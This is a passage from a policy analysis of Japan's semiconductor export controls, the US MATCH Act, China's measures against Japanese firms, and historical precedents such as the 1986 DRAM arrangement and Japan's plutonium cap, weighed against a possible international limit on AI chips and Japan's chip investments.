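A Japanese company that wants to sell a listed deposition tool to a fab in Taiwan can apply for a general bulk licence if its internal compliance system meets METI's standards. The licence covers a range of goods and destinations, so the company doesn't need approval for each contract. METI allows a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

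To sell to a Chinese customer, the same company would need either an individual licence for the single sale or a specific bulk licence, which covers only repeated dealings with one established customer. To apply for an individual licence, the company names the end user and the shipping route and attaches documents such as the contract, drawings of the plant layout and the customer's certificate of intended use for the machine. METI then screens the sale for security risks.

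Firms that want a third type, the special bulk licence, must accept an on-site inspection by METI. Toolmakers accept these inspections in exchange for a simpler procedure, but the government has not yet decided whether officials may inspect AI companies at all.

Companies still commonly ask METI unofficially when they aren't sure whether they need a licence, and Hogan Lovells advises exporters to keep up that contact because the new rules are ambiguous. But a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to ¥1 billion, or up to five times the value of the goods if that is more, and METI can ban it from exporting for up to three years. Selling a ¥2 billion machine illegally could therefore bring a fine of ¥10 billion, a hundred times the maximum that Nikkei reported for the AI law.

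### Where Japan's rule is looser than the American one

CSIS notes that much of the press took China to be the target of METI's ordinance, but the ordinance names no country and requires a licence for every destination. Countries are treated differently in the type of licence required and how closely officials scrutinise the buyer. This lets Tokyo tell Beijing that it has not singled China out, and lets officials decide on sales to Chinese fabs one at a time without announcing a policy.

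Japan also does not control re-exports. If METI licenses a tool for a fab in one country and the owner later sells it to a fab in another, the regulations do not cover the second sale. METI can ask the exporter to agree to report such sales, which Hogan Lovells describes as an arrangement based on goodwill. American law covers both re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The Japanese Act also does not restrict Japanese citizens who live abroad and work for foreign chipmakers.

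The biggest gap is in servicing. Toolmakers keep engineers permanently at customers' fabs to calibrate machines and swap worn parts, because an idle machine loses money. American firms are barred from doing this at China's advanced fabs. Japan and the Netherlands still allow it, even for machines their companies could no longer sell there, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. A Chinese fab that bought an advanced Tokyo Electron etching tool before July 2023 can therefore keep it running with Tokyo Electron's help. ChinaTalk puts income from servicing in China at up to a quarter of a company's total.

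Japan gave Washington much of what it wanted, but excluded a profitable business from the deal and kept discretion over the rest.

### Changes since 2023

METI has since amended the control list or its general export rules several times, but only the first amendment changed the thresholds for the 23 tools.

| In force from | Change | Bearing on chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2024 | New thresholds or other details in seven provisions on the 23 tools, plus new items | Direct. New items include microscopes for imaging chips and know-how for gate-all-around transistors, used in the newest chips |
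| 28 May 2025 | Cooling equipment, silicon and germanium materials, metal 3D printers | Partial, through materials and cooling |
| 9 October 2025 | Wider "catch-all" control on goods that are not on the list | Covers some chips |
| 14 February 2026 | Machines for making peptides, certain metal powders, certain programmable modules | None of the three is a chip tool |

The 2024 change shows an incentive that has little to do with Chinese weapons. METI's slides on the amendment (2024) say that the ministry revised the thresholds in light of other countries' controls and to ensure a "level playing field". A toolmaker suffers if its home government's rules are stricter than those its competitors face. Laxer rules can also hurt it, because Washington may then impose its own license requirement on the sale.

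In September 2024, ASML told shareholders that the Dutch government would take over licensing for two of its scanners from the American government because the Netherlands had updated its own controls. This account comes from Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that opposes tougher American legislation. An allied government can regain control over licensing by matching the American rule. There is no proof that METI had this in mind when it revised its own controls in July 2024, two months before ASML's announcement.

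The 2025 catch-all rule leaves more of the judgement to exporters. A company selling sensitive goods that are not on the control list must now apply for a licence if it concludes that the buyer will probably use them for conventional weapons. METI's slides on the catch-all rule (2025) give machine tools, integrated circuits and drone parts as examples. The ministry can also require a licence for shipments to trusted countries when it suspects that the goods will be re-exported. That narrows the re-export gap at the first sale, although METI's examples do not include chipmaking tools.

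### The MATCH Act

US pressure now comes mostly from Congress. ChinaTalk reports that the United States has not substantively updated its controls on chips and tools since December 2024, and that the Trump administration has considered loosening them. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would write the controls into law and push allies to match them.

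The bill would ban exports of immersion lithography machines to anywhere in China. These machines use deep ultraviolet light and put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns. ASML makes most of them, but the ban would also cover Nikon's NSR-S631E. The bill would also restrict sales to and servicing for the fabs and affiliates of five Chinese companies: SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

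Within 60 days of the law taking effect, American agencies would list the equipment and factories it covers. Under the Senate version, Washington would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent rules, with one possible extension of up to 90 days, according to Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. Amuse on X puts the House version's limit at 240 days, which equals the Senate's if Washington uses the whole extension.

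If an ally has not matched the rules by then, the MATCH bill would require the Commerce Department to apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to that ally's tools. Under this rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or components. Washington used it against Huawei in 2020 and has since extended it to chipmaking equipment. Under the Senate text, officials would have to find that diplomacy had failed and that more delay would materially harm US security before applying the rule to an ally's tools.

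Almost every advanced chipmaking tool contains some American technology, so the rule would apply to Tokyo Electron's machines even if the company built them in Japan and sold them to a Chinese fab. If Tokyo Electron sold them anyway, the United States could fine it, seize assets and cut it off from American technology. The threat is credible because Washington has used similar leverage on other Asian firms. Liu reports that in 2025 Washington withdrew the exemptions that had let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix freely ship equipment containing American technology to their own plants in China.

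The bill's supporters argue that the present arrangement is unfair to American toolmakers and that servicing is the weak point in the controls. Some experts believe that China's most advanced machines would stop working within a year without foreign engineers and parts. ChinaTalk doubts this because the engineers who service these machines in China are mostly Chinese and could be hired by the fabs. Parts are the harder problem, and the bill is vague about them. For example, it is unclear whether the Japanese company Gigaphoton could still supply lasers for ASML's machines.

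Opponents also object to the method. Amuse on X argues that President Trump already has the power to press allies and that a fixed legal test would take away his room to bargain. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

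The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 in April. Its sponsors had already circulated a revision that dropped a China-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools, a market that Tokyo Electron and Lam Research dominate. Tom's Hardware reported that the revision also softened the near-automatic refusal of servicing licences, but Zhang's description of the Senate text in late November still includes a policy of denying those licences.

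In November three House committee chairmen called for Congress to attach MATCH to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. The report describes those bills as restrictions on sales of advanced chips, so it's unclear whether they include MATCH. As of early December Congress had not decided whether to attach MATCH.

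### How Tokyo has responded

The Japanese government had declined to comment publicly on the bill by the spring, and it does not appear to have taken a public position since. The Dutch, by contrast, lobbied against the bill in June, and in November their foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that the aim was to stop it from passing. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November.

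Japan has several plausible reasons for keeping quiet about the bill. If the Dutch defeat it, Japan benefits without having quarrelled with Washington. The April revision also removed a provision that would have hurt Tokyo Electron badly. And because Japan is in a dispute with Beijing over Taiwan, it would look odd defending the right to service Chinese fabs. It may have objected in private.

If the bill passes, Japan will most likely write its own version of the American rule before the deadline, as it did in 2023. METI would then keep control of licensing and could probably change the equipment thresholds by ordinance. Restricting servicing would be harder. Article 25 of the Act covers the transfer of technology, which might include some technical help, but a ban on spare parts and repairs at five named companies would not fit easily into a list that applies to all countries alike. Japan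 would have to depart from that equal treatment, which was part of what distinguished its 2023 rule from the American one.

### What happened to sales in China

Toolmakers' sales to China boomed at first after the controls. ASML, whose home government acted in the same months as Japan's, made about 15 percent of its equipment sales to Chinese firms in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). Chinese fabs were probably buying partly because they feared tighter rules. By one estimate, they now have at least 340 deep ultraviolet machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

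The boom has faded, with China's share of ASML's revenue falling from 29.1 percent in 2025 to 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026. More than three years after Japan's rules took effect, Tokyo Electron still earned a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML did. The main American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, took in a combined $19 billion in China in 2025 even though they faced stricter rules, including the ban on servicing advanced fabs.

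These figures do not isolate the effect of Japan's 23-item list, because Chinese fabs can buy plenty of equipment below its thresholds, METI can license equipment above them, and demand rises and falls with the chip market. They do show that the licence requirement did not close the Chinese market to Japanese toolmakers, which was the worst fear.

Losing sales to Chinese toolmakers is a slower effect of the controls, but it may matter more. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency, but foreign controls give Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to try local machines. Japan is more exposed to this than the Netherlands. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese deposition and etching tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, while Chinese lithography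 is far behind. Fourteen of the 23 items Japan restricts are deposition or etching tools, so China has a fair chance of replacing them. Toolmakers also use their Chinese revenue to fund research, so losing it would hurt their next generation of machines.

### China's measures against Japanese firms

Most of the economic pressure China put on Japan in 2026 stemmed from a dispute over Taiwan, not from the chip controls. In November 2025 Takaichi suggested that Japan's armed forces could become involved if China attacked Taiwan. Beijing responded by limiting flights, advising tourists to stay away and restricting exports of heavy rare earths, according to Outlook India's *China Sanctions 40 Japanese Firms, Tightens Curbs on Dual-use Exports* (2026).

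| Date in 2026 | Measure | Reason China gave |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 20 Japanese entities on an export control list, 20 on a watch list | Japan's "remilitarization" and nuclear ambitions |
| 29 June | Another 20 on each list | Japan's continued military build-up |
| 8 September | Deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane | Dumping that harmed Chinese producers |

The export control list bans exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) from China to the listed organisations. The ban also applies to sellers in other countries if the goods originated in China. For organisations on the watch list, officials check the final user more strictly and refuse anything that would strengthen Japan's armed forces, according to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026). Most organisations on the lists are defence manufacturers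 or military research bodies. *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, names a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries shipbuilding company, the carmaker Subaru and the drone company Terra Drone.

The September measure directly affects the chip industry because it covers dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit thin layers of silicon and other films on wafers. Japan leads in the ultrapure grade. A Chinese importer who buys a million yuan's worth from Japan may have to leave 992,000 yuan with customs as a deposit during the investigation. Shin-Etsu Chemical is among the exporters affected, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026).

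China gave unfair pricing as its reason for the deposits. Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures* describes them as apparently part of the campaign that followed Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan, and the timing supports that. Kihara protested and promised an appropriate response. Industry Minister Ryosei Akazawa said that dual-use export curbs aimed only at Japan went against international trade practice.

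Beijing did not cite Japan's tool controls as the reason for any of these measures, and the first came more than two years after the controls took effect, so it would be wrong to treat them as consequences of the 2023 decision. But Beijing has shown that it can hurt Japanese chip suppliers, and a Japanese ban on servicing Chinese fabs would give it a direct motive to do so.

### Limits on buyers, not on makers

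The 2023 controls are the best evidence that Tokyo will accept binding rules on hardware. Japan adopted them when the United States, its main ally, pressed for them and the government could present them as a matter of national security, which fits a familiar account of how outside pressure moves Japanese policy. The prospect of commercial losses did not stop the government, though it probably helped shape the exceptions. Because this was a single decision, made in private talks, any conclusions drawn from it should be cautious.

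METI has also built up much of the expertise that a chip limit would need. Its guidance on the control list, as amended in November 2025, defines a measure of an AI chip's speed called "total processing performance". Officials take the greatest number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can do each second, in trillions, and double it, because the industry counts each step as two operations. They then multiply by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,000 trillion such steps a second in an eight-bit format, so it scores 2 × 1,000 × 8, or about 16,000. The formula adds up the processors on one circuit but not the chips in a cluster, so inspectors enforcing a cluster-size limit would still have to find out how many chips an owner had linked together.

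The export rules do not limit quantity. Tokyo Electron may build any number of deposition tools and sell them to any customer that METI approves. Japanese fabs may buy them without an export licence, and the government is subsidising those fabs to produce more. An output cap would require Japan to limit production at its own factories and at those in friendly countries, including customers in Taiwan and South Korea that face lighter requirements under the 2023 rules.

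The export provisions of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act likewise cover exports but not domestic production or use. If Japan joined an output cap, METI could use the Act to refuse licences for tools bound for a fab that exceeded its quota, and could tighten the list of controlled tools by ordinance within months. To limit how many AI chips Rapidus made for customers in Japan, or how many a Japanese cloud company kept in its data centres, the government would need the Diet to pass a law.

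## Has Japan ever limited its own output or stocks of a strategic technology?

In February 1987 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), METI's predecessor, asked Japanese chipmakers to cut their output of memory chips by 10 percent. No law allowed MITI to order such a cut, but the firms had largely complied by the end of the year. This is the closest Japan has come to capping chip output. The closest it has come to limiting a stockpile is with plutonium, which it holds under international inspection and has promised since 2018 to reduce. The United States pressed for restraint in both cases.

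### The dispute over cheap memory chips

DRAMs (working-memory chips) from different makers are almost interchangeable, so firms compete mainly on price. In the early 1980s American and Japanese firms expanded their factories expecting a boom, but a two-year slump followed. The price of the 256K DRAM, then the industry's most important chip, fell from nearly $40 to as little as $2, according to Time's *Trade Face-Off*.

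American firms accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which in trade law means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home. In June 1985 the American firms' trade association asked Washington to act against barriers in Japan's market, and Micron filed a dumping complaint. In December the Commerce Department opened a case on 256K and larger DRAMs, the first time it had done so without a company's complaint. In March 1986 it issued a preliminary finding that the dumping margin averaged about 40 percent.

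That figure doesn't prove that Japanese firms were selling at a loss. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, explains that the department compared prices with costs it had constructed. In its case on the older 64K chip, the one Japanese firm with verifiable profit data had made money. Irwin worked in 1986 and 1987 for the president's Council of Economic Advisers, where economists were sceptical of the industry's complaints. Flamm (1993), in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, adds that chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience with a new chip, so even firms competing normally will price below average cost for part of the chip's life.

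In a similar dispute in 1960, MITI had set export quotas and floor prices for transistor radios sold to the United States. This time it was slower to act, and in May 1985 it reportedly turned down an American request to restrain investment in new chip factories. Leaders of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party acted first, urging chipmakers in July to limit exports voluntarily. Within a week, Hitachi announced a 30 percent cut.

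### What the 1986 arrangement required

Japan and the United States reached a deal on 30 July 1986, days before final dumping rulings were due, and signed it on 2 September. The text is in *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986), from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization.

Washington suspended its dumping cases on 256K and larger DRAMs and on EPROMs, another kind of memory chip. In exchange, the Commerce Department set a price floor for each Japanese company every quarter, based on that company's costs. A company with a lower floor could still undercut its rivals, but none could sell in the United States below its own floor. Exporters also had to send MITI their costs and prices for a wider list of chips, and Japan promised "appropriate actions" against sales below fair value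 in the American market.

For other countries, Japan promised only to monitor costs and prices "as appropriate". The Americans understood this as a duty to stop dumping there too, because otherwise cheap Japanese chips would undercut American ones in Europe and Asia. MITI later denied having accepted any such duty.

The arrangement contains no output quota. In its closest clause, both governments declare that they intend to avoid policies that stimulate "inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity". Japan's current support for Rapidus would fit poorly with a clause like that.

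A secret side letter covered foreign firms' chip sales in Japan, where they had 8.5 percent of the market. In it, Japan said that it "recognizes" the American industry's expectation that this share would grow to slightly above 20 percent in five years, and "considers that this can be realized". Washington treated the number as a promise, but Tokyo denied that it had guaranteed anything.

### How MITI made firms produce less

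MITI could hardly raise export prices by decree, so it tried to make chips scarcer. GATT's *Japan* (1988), the report of a panel that examined the arrangement after the European Community complained, describes MITI's methods.

MITI surveyed manufacturers and large buyers every quarter and published forecasts of supply and demand. Officials then urged chipmakers to keep production roughly in line with the forecast. They also met producers and exporters to ask them not to dump, and repeated the request if firms ignored it. Japan told the panel that none of this was legally binding and that MITI gave no company a production quota.

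Two parts of the system did have legal force. Exporters who failed to report prices, or reported false ones, risked up to six months in prison. They also needed export licences, under rules meant to keep sensitive goods from the Soviet bloc. In January 1987 MITI began requiring licences for chip shipments worth more than ¥50,000, down from ¥1 million. Applications almost doubled, and approval took from a couple of weeks to several months. Japan blamed the volume of paperwork, but Irwin notes that delays "could unexpectedly arise" for firms that resisted the production guidelines.

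MITI requested a 10 percent cut in output in February. The actual reduction may have been smaller, because evasion was widespread at first. The Japanese subsidiary of the American firm Texas Instruments was reportedly among the least cooperative. Micron complained that 10 percent was too little, while the American trade association accused MITI of creating artificial shortages. Irwin finds the association's complaint baffling, since lower output followed naturally from the price terms it had demanded.

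The United States checked Japan's compliance itself rather than relying on Japanese reports. In March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured Oki Electric sales agents into selling DRAMs below the floor price in Hong Kong, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. On 17 April President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His officials attributed $135 million of that to dumping in other countries and $165 million to slow progress on market share.

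The tariffs convinced firms that they had better follow MITI's guidance, which the ministry's requests had not done, and some MITI officials were reportedly pleased by this. Prices outside the United States rose to American levels, and in November Washington lifted the last of the tariffs linked to dumping. It kept the market-share tariffs until 1991.

In 1987, the Japanese government's guidance was enough to cut output only once firms faced American tariffs. If Japan offered a voluntary cap on AI chips, a treaty partner would have reason to ask what penalty would replace those tariffs.

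Japan argued that its chip requests did not bind anyone, but in 1988 a GATT panel ruled for the European Community, finding that Japan had broken GATT's rule against restrictions on exports. The offending measures included the use of forecasts to align production, according to the trade bulletin SUNS (1988). An earlier GATT panel on Japanese farm quotas had found that administrative guidance was equivalent to an enforced measure in a society where policy rests on consensus and peer pressure (SUNS, 1987).

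In response, Japan announced that it would collect price data only after export, according to Raghavan (1989). It also dissolved its forecast committee. A cap on AI chips that restricted exports would fall under the same rule today, though governments could invoke a national security exception.

### Who gained from the cuts

DRAM prices usually fall after a chip's introduction, but the price of the 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Flamm finds that American prices on the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery, roughly quadrupled in early 1988.

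The production cuts can explain only part of the price rise. By late 1987 the computer industry was recovering, chip factories were close to full capacity, and MITI had publicly renounced production controls. But MITI reportedly kept guiding investment into 1988, and Irwin argues that the cutback had affected firms' decisions about new capacity. He attributes the price rise to this effect and to the surge in demand. EPROMs also had price floors, but their prices did not jump in a similar way. American firms had never left that market, and Japanese firms held a much smaller share of it.

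Japanese producers made an estimated $1.2 billion on one-megabit DRAMs alone in 1988. Flamm thinks they also learned to cooperate through the arrangement. From 1988, perhaps for the first time, they managed to limit competition in a major chip market without open pressure from the government. American computer makers bore much of the cost. They organised against the price floors in 1989 and got them removed when the two governments renewed the arrangement in 1991.

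South Korean firms also gained, because the arrangement did not cover them. Irwin writes that higher prices accelerated the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai into DRAMs, and Samsung later overtook Toshiba as the world's largest producer. Nobody knows how much Japanese restraint contributed to Korea's rise, but a cap that leaves out a capable producer encourages it to expand.

Japanese officials seem to remember the diplomacy as the worst part. After the GATT ruling, a MITI official told the Los Angeles Times (*Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*) that Japan needed room to manoeuvre between Washington and the Europeans, "otherwise we will be squeezed". In 1993 the foreign share of Japan's chip market fell to about 18 percent after briefly passing 20, and Washington asked for emergency talks. A MITI official told the Wall Street Journal that Japan was increasingly convinced it would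 "never again negotiate a semiconductor-type arrangement".

Two anonymous remarks are weak evidence of institutional memory, and the second concerns the market-share target, which had nothing to do with output. Still, the lesson that an expectation can become an obligation would make a Japanese negotiator wary of any number in a chip treaty, especially a loosely worded one.

### Inspectors and plutonium

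Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Japan's Atomic Energy Basic Act already restricted nuclear work to peaceful purposes. But the government wanted inspectors to treat its nuclear industry no worse than Western Europe's, which had its own inspectorate, and some conservatives in the ruling party disliked permanently giving up the option of building a bomb. In return for joining, Japan secured its access to the foreign fuel and technology its power stations needed.

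IAEA inspection is binding and covers all nuclear material in Japan. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, shows how detailed the accounting is. Operators keep a running balance of their plutonium and check it against a physical inventory. In 2025, the amount measured at Japan's reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, was 3.2 kilograms below the recorded balance, out of almost 3.8 tonnes. Such gaps can come from measurement errors or from powder that sticks to equipment. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb. In June 2026 it concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use.

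Inspections do not limit how much plutonium Japan may hold, and Japan holds a lot. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Japan was the only state without nuclear weapons pursuing commercial reprocessing. Japan planned to burn the plutonium in reactors as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which blends it with uranium. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, most of Japan's reactors stood idle, and few of those that restarted could use MOX.

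In July 2018 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which sets nuclear policy, pledged to reduce the country's plutonium stock, then about 47 tonnes, and not to let it exceed that level. The Associated Press (2018) described an earlier step that month as an apparent response to pressure from Washington, which was trying to get North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. The American agreement that lets Japan reprocess fuel also reached the end of its initial thirty-year term that month and continued without renegotiation. Japan thus kept its reprocessing programme, which was probably its main aim.

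The policy is not a statute. The commission asks power companies and the state research agency to publish yearly plans for using their plutonium, and it reviews those plans.

| End of year | In Japan (tonnes) | Abroad (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.6 | 35.8 | 44.5 |
| 2024 | 8.6 | 35.8 | 44.4 |
| 2025 | 9.9 | 34.5 | 44.4 |

The rounded parts don't always add up to the totals. The 2023 total comes from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025), and the figure abroad for that year is approximate. The ceiling has held, but the reduction has stalled. Reactors loaded no new MOX fuel in 2024 or 2025, and the tiny fall since 2023 is due to radioactive decay, as the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) explains. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the state research body, forecasts no change in its own 3.6 tonnes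 through fiscal 2028 in its *Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026).

The effect of a limit also depends on what it counts. In 2025 power companies brought 1.3 tonnes of plutonium home from France as MOX fuel for the Takahama power station. This raised the amount inside Japan by 15 percent but did not change the amount Japan owns. Drafters of a chip stockpile limit would likewise have to decide whether to count chips that a Japanese company owns in a data centre abroad. The plutonium policy also leaves out plutonium still in spent fuel, which rose by ten tonnes in 2025, to 201 tonnes.

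Critics doubt that the public figures will stay informative. In *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, Hajime Matsukubo complains that since its end-2022 release, the government has combined the holdings of two operators and given less detail on each stage of processing. He expects this to matter more if the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, is finished. The plant would also seriously test the ceiling for the first time, because it would add plutonium faster than Japan could use it with reactors idle.

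### Where the likeness to a chip limit fails

| | Memory chips, 1986–91 | Nuclear inspection, since 1976 | Plutonium stock, since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pressed | US government and chipmakers | US and other sponsors of the NPT | Washington, apparently |
| What Japan received | Suspended dumping cases | Access to fuel and technology | Continued reprocessing with less friction |
| Legal force | Price terms agreed between governments; output cuts by guidance | Treaty | Commission policy |
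| Who checked | MITI, the Commerce Department, US intelligence | IAEA | Japan's own annual accounts, with IAEA inspection |
| Did it hold? | Only after the tariffs | Yes | No growth, little recent reduction |

MITI's cuts to chip output began in a slump, when chipmakers stood to gain from scarcity. The controls became irrelevant once demand recovered, and the ministry dropped them after about nine months. A cap on AI chips would have to hold while demand exceeded supply and each extra chip was profitable. Japan has never tried to limit output under those conditions.

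In 1987 Washington wanted higher DRAM prices, and once prices rose it had no reason to care how many chips Japan made. Governments that feared advanced AI would care about the number of chips, so they would need the kind of counts that MITI never had to show anyone.

Japan also dominated the product it was restraining, and most of it came from a few large firms that MITI could summon to a meeting. Today such a meeting would cover little of the world's AI chip production. METI could press state-backed Rapidus and toolmakers that need export licences. That might be enough to support other countries' limits, but it wouldn't amount to a cap of Japan's own.

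A more basic difference is that using plutonium reduces the stock, while AI chips stay in the stock as they are used. The 2018 policy lets power companies burn as much plutonium as they like, but a cap on the stock of chips would also cap their use. Japan would give up far more by accepting such a cap than by promising not to accumulate a material that it has struggled to use, earns nothing from storing, and has to guard.

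The nuclear precedent fits inspection best, although chips would be harder to find than reactors. For decades, Japan has let foreign inspectors into its most sensitive civilian nuclear plants under the NPT, which allows five states to keep weapons it forbids to everyone else. Japan would face a similar inequality under the MIRI draft, whose council would be American and Chinese. The draft's 120-day deadline for declaring clusters would start only once the treaty took effect, and Japan might take longer than that to ratify it. Japan took six years to ratify the NPT, even though its own law already confined nuclear work to peaceful uses.

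## What would Japan lose or gain under a chip limit?

Japan cut its output of memory chips during a slump, and it capped a stock of plutonium that it had struggled to use. AI chips are different because the government badly wants more of them. It has spent heavily since 2021 to bring advanced chipmaking back to Japan, and the Japan Growth Strategy of July 2026 lists AI and chips first among its sectors. Whatever their usual approach to diplomacy, Japanese officials would have to consider how a chip limit would affect that investment.

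### What the government is paying for

The strategy identifies 62 products and technologies across 17 sectors. The government expects public and private investment in them to exceed ¥370 trillion by fiscal 2040, including the ¥101.6 trillion for AI and chips. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 370 T. Yen in Strategic Investments by FY 2040* gives ¥68 trillion for semiconductors and ¥10.5 trillion for physical AI, which controls robots and other machines.

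These sums are forecasts, and most of the money is not in any budget. According to minutes published by Japan's Cabinet Office, ministries asked leading companies and trade bodies what they expected to invest, then added public and private money together. The government plans to revise the total over time. Its sales targets are a better guide to the growth it wants. According to 永濱 (2026), in *経済財政諮問会議（2026年6月24日）解説*, it aims for domestic chip sales of ¥15 trillion in 2030 and ¥40 trillion in 2040. The targets cover all chips, so Japan could still meet them under an output cap on AI chips, but the cap would remove one of the fastest-growing parts of the market.

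The budget for fiscal 2027 is a better measure of public money. METI has asked for ¥7.8 trillion, of which about ¥2 trillion would go to AI, chips and robotics, according to 聯合新聞網's *日本政府明年度預算將創高 估達8,950億美元*. An earlier Jiji Press report, *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget*, put the request at about 2.5 times the previous year's. That comparison overstates the growth, because the ministry now includes spending it used to seek in supplementary budgets. Much of the request falls under a new investment category for which the government set no ceiling.

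The government plans to settle the details at the end of 2026, when it adopts the budget and a programme to carry out the strategy. Takaichi told her growth council in October that the five years from April 2027 would be a period of intensive investment, and that the programme would set out priority sectors and amounts, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Compile Action Plan for Spreading AI Use*. In November the council chose 28 of the 62 items as priorities, including chips, data centres and physical AI. Takaichi said then that building a domestic chip supply chain would take large-scale support, according to UA.News' *Japan identifies 28 investment areas worth over ¥370 trillion*.

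The government is also trying to make it easier to build data centres. They need large batteries to keep running when the power supply falters, but fire and building laws treat lithium-ion batteries as hazardous, which makes it hard to install enough. In June a government council on regulatory reform proposed exempting the batteries and applying separate safety standards, Jiji Press reported. Takaichi promised reforms suited to the "AI era". If the government limited cluster size, it would be restricting what these reforms are meant to encourage.

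### Rapidus and the Kumamoto plants

Rapidus is the riskiest of Japan's chip projects and probably the one that an output cap would hurt most. The company was founded in 2022 and has never sold a chip commercially. It plans to make 2-nanometre chips, among the most advanced in the world, on the northern island of Hokkaido.

The state has taken on much of the financial risk of Rapidus. METI has decided to provide about ¥2.4 trillion in research and development aid and is considering another ¥300 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus*. Japan's three largest banks plan to lend around ¥2 trillion, and METI would guarantee about 80 percent of that. METI also wants to raise the government's shareholding from ¥250 billion to ¥650 billion by fiscal 2029, according to *Japan Govt to Invest 400 B. Yen More in Rapidus*. If these plans go ahead,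 aid, shares and guarantees would total about ¥4.65 trillion, excluding the extra ¥300 billion.

Accounts of Rapidus's progress conflict. Kazumi Nishikawa, a METI official, told Nippon.com that the company was advancing steadily and had passed the technical reviews of NEDO, a state research-funding agency. But *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that the company had made working transistors and was having much more trouble combining them into SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. Without working SRAM, Rapidus could not make a useful AI chip.

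On 3 December Rapidus postponed production of some of its most advanced chips to the year ending March 2029 or later. According to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*, a spokesperson said that potential customers' requirements were rising as AI advanced, and that other chips would still go into production in the year ending March 2028. Nikkei attributed the delay to technical difficulties. It reported, according to 聯合新聞網's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*, that the delayed version is the one for AI and that a standard version for cars and robots will come first, in small quantities. Rapidus needs AI chips for its large orders, so the delay could upset its plans to generate cash from its operations in fiscal 2029 and list its shares in fiscal 2031.

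Rapidus also needs customers. An investment director told Reuters, "The biggest question for Rapidus is still who will actually fill the fab" (Khaleej Times, *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*, 2026). An executive at a potential customer feared that a company leaving TSMC for Rapidus could not go back if the move failed.

TSMC's plants in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, are a safer investment. The first already makes older types of chip. TSMC is still building the second, and METI approved a new plan for it on 16 October. The second plant will start making 3-nanometre chips, the first produced in Japan, in December 2028, because TSMC expects demand from AI to grow. Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026) gives a first-phase capacity of 6,000 wafers a month, against 48,000 in the original plan for less advanced chips. METI will pay ¥645.1 billion of the ¥1.7 trillion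 cost, or 38 percent, according to Jawa Pos' *TSMC Bakal Produksi Cip 3 Nanometer di Kumamoto*.

TSMC may add capacity later if the government pays more. It has said it will invest in phases, depending on market demand and government support, according to The Tribune's *TSMC plans 3nm semiconductor manufacturing at second Japan factory*. An output cap agreed before December 2028 could therefore leave Japan with only a small, expensive first phase.

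### The fear of becoming an "AI colony"

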